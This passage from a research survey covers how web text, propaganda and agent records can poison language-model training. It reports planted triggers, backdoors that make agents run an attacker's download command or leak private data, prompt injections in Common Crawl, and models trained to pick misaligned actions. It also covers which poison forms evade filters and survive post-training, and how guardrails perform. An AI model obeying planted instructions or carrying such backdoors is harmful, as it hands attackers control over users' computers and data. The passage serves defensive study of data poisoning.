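| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Larger models were more sensitive to small amounts of planted text before tuning, but little of the effect remained in the two largest models afterwards. The researchers used only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of one to three points are weak evidence that any effect remained. These results come from the planted text that looked most like a chat transcript. A version without speaker labels, which would be harder to filter out, worked about as well before tuning but had almost no effect on the two largest models after it.

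The smallest share in the table, 0.001%, is about 59 million tokens in a training set the size of Olmo 3's. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, more than a million comments would have to survive every filter to reach that share. If the effect of planted text depends on its share of the training data, promoting Alder kettles through comments would be a very large undertaking. It would be easier in a language with less text on the web, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share.

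Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip comments before training or filter them separately from the main text. Developers could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat new comments with more suspicion. Websites could require accounts and limit how fast people can post. WordPress appeared on 85% of the pages with comments, so changes to it could block much of the text planted this way.

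### Propaganda and deliberate junk in Common Crawl

People have already tried to influence training data. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of items, and researchers who follow it believe that language models are among its intended audiences. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for the network's pages and for material from other influence operations. The lab also gave Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known articles to see whether the model would reproduce the rest.

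Poison Fountain tries to make AI models worse by having website owners send AI crawlers to a feed that generates faulty text and code. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project had just launched and that, according to a source quoted by The Register, its members work for major US AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of Poison Fountain and of tarpits such as Nepenthes, which are programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

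| Material | In Common Crawl | In a training set | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda pages | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown, since most are newer than the model DFRLab tested |
| A 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT | At least 17 captures | Very probably | Llama continued it almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No sign | None found |
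| News pages of Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Empty pages without the articles | No sign | None found |
| Poison Fountain | 14 captures | Unknown | No test |
| Nepenthes | 511 captures in the first half of 2026 | One page in the public dataset FineWeb | No test |

There were 37 Pravda pages in November 2024, and the number grew quickly after that. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's sitemap, a directory that helps crawlers find every page. It says this much propaganda will almost certainly skew future models' answers, but its audit can't establish that. Each Common Crawl release has about 2 billion pages, and developers' filters could remove much of the Pravda material before training.

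The number of archived pages poorly predicted what Llama could reproduce. Llama reproduced the RT article, which repeated a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost verbatim, but it did not do this with anything from Reliable Russian News. DFRLab thinks the repeated captures explain the difference, but other websites may also have copied the article. A model can train on a text without being able to recite it, so a failed test does not prove the text was missing from the data. Reciting an article when given its first sentence also does not show that the model would repeat the claim when asked about Ukraine.

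Whether planted text enters training data can depend on a site's design. The Glassbridge network's news pages load their text with JavaScript, so Common Crawl archived them without the articles. Press releases on the network's sites don't need JavaScript, and Llama reproduced one almost word for word.

Tests on chatbots don't settle whether Pravda has affected training. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, notes that some studies found leading models repeating the network's narratives up to 33% of the time, while its own study found that popular models rarely cited the network's links. Many chatbots search the web, so a false claim in an answer could come from a page the chatbot just read rather than from its training data.

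Counting pages by site name can also overstate the amount of propaganda. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi found 21,998 documents from "Pravda" websites in the higher-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from Nvidia. But the pages he counted in Common Crawl go back to 2013 and are mostly in Ukrainian and Slovak, so they probably include ordinary newspapers with "Pravda" in their names. He classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

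### What the filters do with faulty text

Zhang and colleagues checked 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output by hand and found errors in 68%, such as invented facts and broken program logic. They then ran a larger collection of the output, and ordinary material for comparison, through copies of three public text pipelines. The table shows how much each pipeline kept.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
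|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes text based on web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Two pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary pages, partly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. The pipelines that rejected most of it did so mainly because it looked like technical documentation, and they rejected genuine documentation too. No pipeline removed it for its errors. For another tarpit, changes in page format reduced the share that FineWeb kept from 92% to zero.

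The filters barely distinguished faulty program code from ordinary code. The pipeline behind the code model StarCoder2 kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. However, that pipeline takes code from public repositories, not web crawls, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code there. Using language models to find the errors is not yet a simple fix, because the six that Zhang and colleagues tried often disagreed with the human reviewers.

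Even so, little of this junk has reached the public data the researchers examined. All 14 Poison Fountain captures came from the developer's own feed, and Common Crawl had no record of the one independent copy they checked. Common Crawl captured 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze in two crawls, but the researchers found only one Nepenthes page in the more than 443 million FineWeb documents they searched from those crawls. They did not train any models on this material.

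### Planted instructions

The Pravda articles contain claims that a model might learn to repeat, and Poison Fountain's output might make a model less accurate. Neither is designed to make an agent carry out a particular task.

Common Crawl contains text written for that purpose, as the count by Khodayari and colleagues showed. When Google searched the archive for prompt injections, many of the hits were research papers, blog posts and security articles about such attacks. The actual injections included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search optimisation and some malicious attacks, according to SecurityWeek. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but no sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

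People who plant instructions in web pages want an agent to read the page and obey. In pretraining, a model only learns to predict the words of these instructions, which is different from following them. It also trains on many articles that quote such instructions as examples of attacks. Some planted instructions are in HTML comments or page metadata, which text extraction would probably discard.

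Attackers who want to train a behaviour into a model can plant examples of it, such as questions containing a trigger, each followed by the unwanted answer. Ordinary filters are a weak defence. Zhang and colleagues compared the poisoned examples from three published attacks with clean versions of the same texts. The shares of poisoned and clean texts that each filtering pipeline kept differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

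Rewriting the data is more effective against triggers. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues tried this on planted pages that had already passed the filters. In an attack meant to unlock harmful answers, the trigger survived in only 6.7% of pages, but the harmful content survived in 70.0%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore remove most artificial triggers like this one but could leave a false claim about Alder kettles in about two pages out of three.

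## Whether a backdoor learned from web text survives later training

Planted text that passes a developer's filters can still lose its effect later in training. After pretraining, the model goes through several stages of post-training on more carefully chosen data, and someone who only plants web pages has no access to these stages. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded during post-training in their larger models. A backdoor may last longer because post-training gives the model few chances to unlearn it.

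### Why post-training can leave a backdoor in place

Training corrects a model where its output differs from the training examples. Suppose a model has learned to favour Alder kettles only when a request contains an unusual phrase. If no post-training example contains the phrase, the model never gives the unwanted answer during training, so training doesn't correct it directly. The backdoor can still weaken, because every training step changes the weights and some of those changes may disrupt it by accident.

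Testing can miss the backdoor for the same reason. If the phrase appeared in one request in a million, a developer who tried 10,000 ordinary requests would have about a 1% chance of including it at least once.

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic brought this problem to wide attention with their 2024 Sleeper Agents study. They gave a model from the Claude family two kinds of backdoor, one that made it put security flaws into code and another that made it answer with a hostile phrase. Both survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

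Hubinger and colleagues created these backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, question whether a real attacker would have that access. An attacker who publishes a web page can influence only the pretraining data, and the planted text is a tiny share of it. Sleeper Agents is therefore evidence about what happens once a model has a backdoor, but it doesn't establish whether web text could create one.

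### Four attacks during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from the attacker. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with two common methods, using only clean data. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

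The planted documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers tested four attacks, each in separate models:

| Attack | Needs a trigger | Behaviour it teaches | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Answering with gibberish | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Yes | Repeating the text in the context | Above 1 billion parameters, more leakage than a handwritten attack got from clean models |
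| Jailbreaking | Yes | Complying with harmful requests | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | No | Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after post-training, even if that effect had weakened. Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor wrote as coherently as clean ones.

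Jailbreaking probably failed because the post-training data paired harmful requests with safe answers. None of these requests contained the trigger, but the examples still taught the models the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The trigger did have some effect, often making the poisoned models incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour, and that more capable ones might learn it.

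Belief manipulation is the closest of the four to a planted preference for Alder. It needs no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the subject. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted. Graf and colleagues planted similar preferences, also at 0.1% of the data, and these mostly disappeared during tuning. The two studies used different tuning data, so it is still uncertain how well a brand preference lasts.

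Only the gibberish attack was tested with smaller shares of planted text. It clearly survived post-training when planted text made up 0.001% of the data, and it worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. Gibberish was the most effective of the four attacks, so the others may need more planted text.

### A number of documents or a share of the data

The amount of text in a 0.1% share depends on the size of the training set. In one the size of Olmo 3's, it would be about 5.9 billion tokens. If an attacker always needed the same share, larger models would be safer because they train on more data.

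Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination three times. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

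The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 documents but never with 100. The researchers measured success by how unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks ended above 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, their share of the data is:

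Share = 420,000 / (20 × number of parameters)

The last column below shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had depended on matching the share in the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
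| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it saw more than 20 times as much clean text. The 0.1% share used in the main tests by Zhang and colleagues would have meant about 155,000 poisoned documents of this length for the largest model. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text.

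The earlier results on gibberish are consistent with this. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attack clearly worked with about a million planted tokens but not with 100,000. In those by Souly and colleagues, it began to work somewhere between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000. Both studies therefore suggest that this particular behaviour takes a few hundred thousand planted tokens, whatever percentage of the training data that is.

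The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share for a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues trained it into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming pretraining from a saved copy. In fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the full set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

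Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions against giving too much weight to the exact figure, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page entered the training data could make that page longer. It thinks the harder problem is getting any chosen text into the data, which depends on the crawlers and filters.

### How clean training wears a backdoor down

The 250-document result is for models at the end of pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not post-train those models, and they say they have not assessed whether such backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They did study backdoor fading in some of their smaller experiments.

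After the German backdoor reached a success rate of nearly 100% in Pythia, the researchers continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. They had too few cases to explain the differences. In another run, the model at first sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, but the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly, so a weakened backdoor can be harder to find by chance.

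Clean fine-tuning could remove more. In one test, training Llama 3.1 8B on about 100,000 clean examples after all the poisoned ones reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. A backdoor learned early in training may therefore largely disappear if enough training of the right kind follows.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained the models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 examples were enough to bring it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to include such examples unless safety training already covers the behaviour. That would help explain why jailbreaking disappeared in Zhang and colleagues' experiments while gibberish survived.

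*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning on clean examples also substantially eroded existing backdoors in software engineering agents.

### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

A backdoor in an agent could do more damage than one that produces gibberish, because the agent can act. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed such a backdoor from the pretraining data to a finished command-line agent. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

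The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. In the main experiment, each trained on 100 billion tokens of the web dataset FineWeb, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. The researchers added the poisoned documents to a dataset that was already filtered, so none of those documents had to pass the filters that stop most planted comments. Three stages of clean post-training followed:

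- Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work or programming.
- Preference training, again by direct preference optimisation, used about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
- Reinforcement learning gave the model 200 command-line tasks to attempt repeatedly, and software rewarded correct solutions.

They also compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was a type of text that could occur naturally in a particular target's requests, so the attacker would have nothing more to do once the model had learned the backdoor.

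The table shows the results after each stage for the more effective type of poisoned document. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each of about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, and counted a request as a success if the planted command appeared in at least one try.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
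|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Clean fine-tuning raised the success rate. Hu and colleagues explain that a model fresh from pretraining doesn't yet know the conversation format used in the test requests. Fine-tuning teaches it to respond to requests with commands, which allows the backdoor to appear in its responses. Preference training then changed the rates little. Reinforcement learning lowered them somewhat, except in the largest model with the ordinary trigger.

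Each figure is the average of three training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, and results often varied between runs. With the ordinary trigger, the final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest model. An attacker who planted the same text twice could therefore get quite different results in the smaller models.

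The poison almost certainly caused the behaviour. The researchers trained one model of each size without it, and none of these ever produced the command, with or without a trigger. The finished poisoned models did not produce it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. When the researchers removed the rare trigger from its test requests, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of tries.

Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all the post-training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of a command in 67.2% of cases, and the clean model did so in 64.6%.

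These tests checked the agent's text but did not run the commands. Another language model reviewed a sample of the planted commands and judged that 98.5% of those set off by the ordinary trigger would have worked, compared with 93.7% of those set off by the rare one.

The final success rate depended heavily on the form of the planted documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant issued the command, like the documents in the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues. Others described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as though it were a fact. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the final success rate was 3.2% with the imitated conversations and 92.7% with the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training easily overwrites a pattern of response but not a belief, because it teaches the model how to use tools and does not address the false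 fact. Their experiments did not test this explanation directly.

The result makes filtering harder because, in this study, a developer who searched the web text for imitation chat transcripts would have removed the less dangerous documents and missed the more dangerous ones.

### One try and thirty-two tries

The 92.7% figure does not mean that the agent obeyed the trigger 92.7% of the time. It counts a request as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command. As with planted memories over many tasks, repetition can turn a modest rate into a high one. Over 32 tries, an independent 5% chance per try becomes:

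1 − (1 − 0.05)³² = 81%

Hu and colleagues also published the rates for single tries. The next table compares them with the rates for 32 tries and with the rates the formula would predict if every try had the same chance. All figures are for finished agents.

| Trigger and parameters | Single try | Any of 32, predicted | Any of 32, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 3% | 2.1% |
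| Rare, 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 12% | 4.0% |
| Rare, 4 billion | 1.8% | 44% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary, 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 20% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary, 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 98% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, 4 billion | 50.9% | Almost 100% | 92.7% |

The observed rates are lower because the successes cluster. Some requests set off the backdoor repeatedly, while others never do. Differences between the three training runs add to the effect.

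Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker might need only one success. That is reasonable for a widely used agent, but the measure repeats the same request, while many users would send different ones. At the single-try rate of 1.8%, a trigger that reached 32 unrelated requests would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once, far more than the 10.5% observed with repeated requests.

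The single-try rate is the relevant one for a user who encounters the trigger once. For the largest model with the ordinary trigger, it is about 51%, which is still very high for a command that hands over control of a computer. It is under 2% with the rare trigger, which an attacker could place on a web page.

### Fewer planted documents

In the main experiment, 0.1% of the data was roughly 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with only one training run for each setting. In the largest model with the rare trigger, the final 32-try rate was 20.0% with the full amount, 0.8% with 50,000 documents, and 1.4% with 2,500 documents (0.0005% of the data).

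The command's single-try rate was only 0.04% with 50,000 documents and 0.07% with 2,500, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. But the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that a trace of the backdoor survived.

All five runs with 250 documents, which covered both triggers and included the largest model, scored 0.0% after every stage of post-training. Souly and colleagues found 250 documents sufficient, but theirs contained about eight times as much text. Documents in the agent study averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held around 50,000. The 2,500-document run, with about 500,000 tokens, is a better match. It produced the agent's command in at most 1.4% of cases, even with 32 tries and a model of 4 billion parameters, whereas a similar amount of text in Souly and colleagues' study reliably produced gibberish straight after pretraining.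 The command was harder to learn than gibberish, and it also had to survive post-training.

Another group of runs adjusted the amount of training data to the size of the model. Three settings used 50,000 documents and the rare trigger:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share poisoned | Any of 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
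| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |

The three rates don't fit any of the simple explanations. They should be similar if only the number of documents mattered, highest for the smallest model if the share decided the result, and highest for the largest model if larger models were always more vulnerable. One training run per setting is too few to rule out any of these explanations, especially since runs at the full amount varied so widely. But the main experiment, which used the same share for every model, showed a clear increase with model size. That increase does not appear here, where the number of documents is the same.

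### A behaviour missing from the training text

In all these attacks, the planted documents contained the trigger and the behaviour together, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for them. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn a secret response to a secret prompt even if neither appears in its training data. Specially prepared texts push the model's weights in the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response would have.

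Their purpose was to help dataset owners find out whether someone had trained on their data. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough for the test to detect the secret with near certainty. The test checks whether the right words rank among the model's most likely next words, so the model doesn't need to output the secret. This is a weaker effect than an agent issuing a command.

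The method is also easier to stop than it sounds, because the prepared texts read like nonsense and a standard quality classifier marked every one of them as low quality. Preparing them required knowing how the target model divides text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secrets survive post-training. Their result is mainly a warning that searching a dataset for a known trigger cannot prove that a model trained on it hasn't learned the trigger.

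### Web text that shapes a model without a trigger

Pretraining can also leave lasting tendencies that no one planted and that need no trigger. People write a lot online about AI systems that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining a model on such text makes it more likely to behave that way.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web data, and another got data with most discussion of AI removed by a word filter. Two more got ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents. In one model's documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The table shows how often each model, before any post-training,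 chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that went against what its developers or users would want.

| Text about AI | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents described situations like those in the article-based scenarios, and none drew on the textbooks. The examples of good behaviour carried over to new situations, but the examples of bad behaviour had no effect beyond the situations they covered. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced by repeating others, so it changed more than the model's view of AI.

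All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the influence of the good examples lasted. With a standard instruction to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

The bad examples did not have the same lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to unwanted behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the increase in misaligned choices persisted, so timing seems to matter as well as quantity.

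These documents made up about 5.5 billion tokens, thousands of times more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. An attacker could not easily plant that much unnoticed. But the study found an effect of pretraining that survived two stages of post-training without a trigger to hide it. It tested the models by having them choose between two written answers, and they were too weak for realistic work as agents.

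### Whether larger models are at greater risk

Hu and colleagues expect the most advanced commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own. Their main experiment supports this, since the final success rate with the ordinary trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. The Sleeper Agents backdoors also persisted better in larger models.

But the agent study kept the poisoned share at 0.1% and trained every model on the same amount of text. In a training set the size of Olmo 3's, that share would be about 30 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need at least 100,000 attempts to get 250 planted pages into the training data. At that rate, 30 million would take about 12 billion attempts, so an attacker could not realistically reach 0.1% by posting comments on other people's websites.

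The attack would be far more practical if a small, fixed number of documents were enough at any scale. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, regardless of model size, in models of up to 13 billion parameters before post-training. None of these experiments has found that a few hundred documents can make a finished agent carry out a harmful command. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that poisoning could teach a frontier model to steal data.

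Commercial training is also longer and more varied. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that emphasises high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say that no one knows how this stage would affect poisoning. Their reinforcement learning used only 200 single-step tasks. More clean training might weaken a backdoor, as it did in some of the tests by Souly and colleagues. It might also make the backdoor more useful to an attacker by making the agent more capable, much as fine-tuning first allowed the planted command to appear.

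The planted command was simple, because the agent only had to reproduce a fixed piece of text. Hu and colleagues did not test whether an agent could learn to adapt its actions to the computer it is working on, or to add a different subtle flaw to each program it writes, as a more capable attacker might want. Their models also had limited skill, since the largest poisoned ones matched the reference command exactly in only 11.5% of ordinary test cases.

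Outside researchers can rarely afford to pretrain models at commercial scale, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, in different amounts, and check which ones remain when training ends.

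## Fine-tuning on web data and on agents' own records

In pretraining, planted text is diluted by trillions of tokens of other text. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, often a few thousand examples, but developers choose them more carefully, so strangers have fewer ways to plant text in them. One way is through agents, because developers record what agents read and do and train later models on the records. A page that an agent opened once can then affect a model's weights even if no crawler collected it.

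### How a record becomes training data

A record lists what an agent saw at each step of a task and what it did next. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues explain in *Kerkoporta* (2026) that conventional fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce only the agent's part. The model receives the user's request and the pages the agent opened as context but does not learn to predict them.

The agent's response to a planted line therefore matters more than the line itself. If an agent reads that Alder kettles are best and ignores it, the next model trained on that record learns to ignore such lines, but if the agent puts Alder at the top of its list, the model learns to do the same. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the first case as a defence by inserting injections into records of good work and keeping the correct actions, so that the model learns to carry on with the user's task.

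Some records come from ordinary use, such as the personal chats that OpenAI's policy allows it to train on. Whether these chats include text from web pages depends on how the developer prepares the data.

Developers also run agents specifically to produce records for training. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a model for command-line work that trained on episodes from several agents, including different versions of Claude Code and Codex. Its developers sort failures by cause before they use an episode. They treat the model's mistakes as something to learn from, but not faults in the test environment, and they hold back an episode if the program that grades the work fails. These rules keep broken episodes from distorting the training, but they do not address an episode in which the agent finishes its task and also obeys a planted instruction.

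A cheaper method is to let a strong "teacher" model browse or use tools without supervision, and then fine-tune a smaller "student" on its records. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied how attackers could exploit this.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Boisvert and colleagues first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, posing as a supplier who adds bad records to an otherwise good collection. In each bad record, the agent sees a trigger and sends private information to an outside server. The test environments were τ-Bench, which simulates a shop's customer service, and WebArena, which tests agents that browse websites.

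The customer service set had 4,000 clean records. With 40 poisoned records added, the attack never succeeded. With 80, it succeeded in about 1% of tasks, and with 100, in 97%. The browsing set had about 45,000 examples, each a single step. The attack first succeeded there with 225 poisoned examples and reached a 99% success rate with 454. The browsing attack needed more poisoned examples, but they made up a smaller share of the data. The two environments differ in too many ways to show whether the size of the set was the reason.

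In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned chat models, not agents, on sets that ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In the poisoned examples, a harmful question ended with a trigger word and the answer was just "Sure". None of the training answers contained anything harmful, so a filter for harmful answers would have removed nothing.

About 50 poisoned examples were enough to make the trigger work regardless of the size of the training set, which is 5% of the smallest set and 0.5% of the largest. Beyond that number, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters almost always began their answers to triggered questions with "Sure", and in 60% to 80% of cases they then gave a harmful answer. In the researchers' example for the smaller model, harmful answers stayed below 15% without the trigger. The threshold of about 50 examples is close to the one Souly and colleagues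 found when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Tan and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a different result. It learned to reply "Sure" just as reliably, but it stopped after that word, and its rate of harmful answers stayed near zero. The researchers suggest that its more extensive safety training separated agreeing to a request from carrying it out. So a small number of examples may be enough to teach a response to a trigger, while the harm that follows depends on the model's earlier training.

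The poisoning worked less well when Tan and colleagues used only harmless questions in the poisoned examples. It then took about 150 poisoned examples to make the "Sure" response reliable, and the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered questions. Each of the main tests used 100 questions and one language model to judge the answers, so the exact percentages are less certain than the threshold.

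Someone who only publishes a web page would not normally have the access that either attack requires. Tan and colleagues assume the attacker is a contractor, an annotator or a company that supplies data, because the attacker has to choose both the question and the answer. In Boisvert and colleagues' direct attack, the attacker likewise supplies finished records.

### From a planted page to changed weights

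Boisvert and colleagues also tested the whole path from a web page, through an agent's record, to a model's weights, using WebArena's test websites rather than the live web. The attacker could change what the teacher saw but had no access to the training set.

Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B explored the sites without supervision, and some of the pages contained hidden instructions to leak data. A second copy of the model wrote a goal to match what each agent had done. A third copy scored whether the record made sense for that goal, and only records with high scores went into the training set. Some records in which the agent had obeyed the hidden instructions passed both steps. The researchers then fine-tuned a student model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the training set.

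In the customer service version, the attacker controlled the output of one of the agent's tools instead of a web page, and the student was Qwen2.5 7B. The table compares each student before and after fine-tuning, when given the same planted text as the teacher.

| Environment | Poisoned examples | Attack success before | Attack success after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
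| Customer service | 200 of about 4,000 | 17% | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| Web browsing | 1,242 of about 54,000 | 41% | 91.7% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

Both student models became better at their tasks and more likely to follow the attacker's instructions. A developer who checked only task performance would have seen an improvement.

The increase in attack success may overstate the effect of the poisoned records. Before fine-tuning, the browsing student completed hardly any tasks, so part of the increase could come from it learning to carry out actions at all. A student trained on clean records and shown the same planted text would be a better comparison.

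The student also had to see the planted text again before it leaked anything, because that text served as the trigger. This could happen if the student returned to the attacker's page or found a copy elsewhere. The training left the student with a lasting weakness to one particular text, not an instruction that kept working by itself. Removing that text from the web would leave the weakness in place but make it unlikely to be triggered.

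An outsider with a web page could plant text for the browsing attack, but probably could not poison enough of the training data. About one training example in 43 was poisoned, which required the teacher to encounter planted text repeatedly. Agents collecting records would seldom visit a single page on the open web that often, though Boisvert and colleagues suggest that an attacker might control a large pool of websites. The experiment does not show what one visit would do. For the customer service attack, the outsider would have to control a tool that the agent uses.

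### Screening the records

The poisoned records in these two tests contained the injected instructions in full, which should make them easier to find. Boisvert and colleagues screened the records with four guardrail models, which check text for harmful content or attacks.

| Guardrail model | Browsing: poisoned found | Browsing: clean flagged | Customer service: poisoned found | Customer service: clean flagged |
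|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

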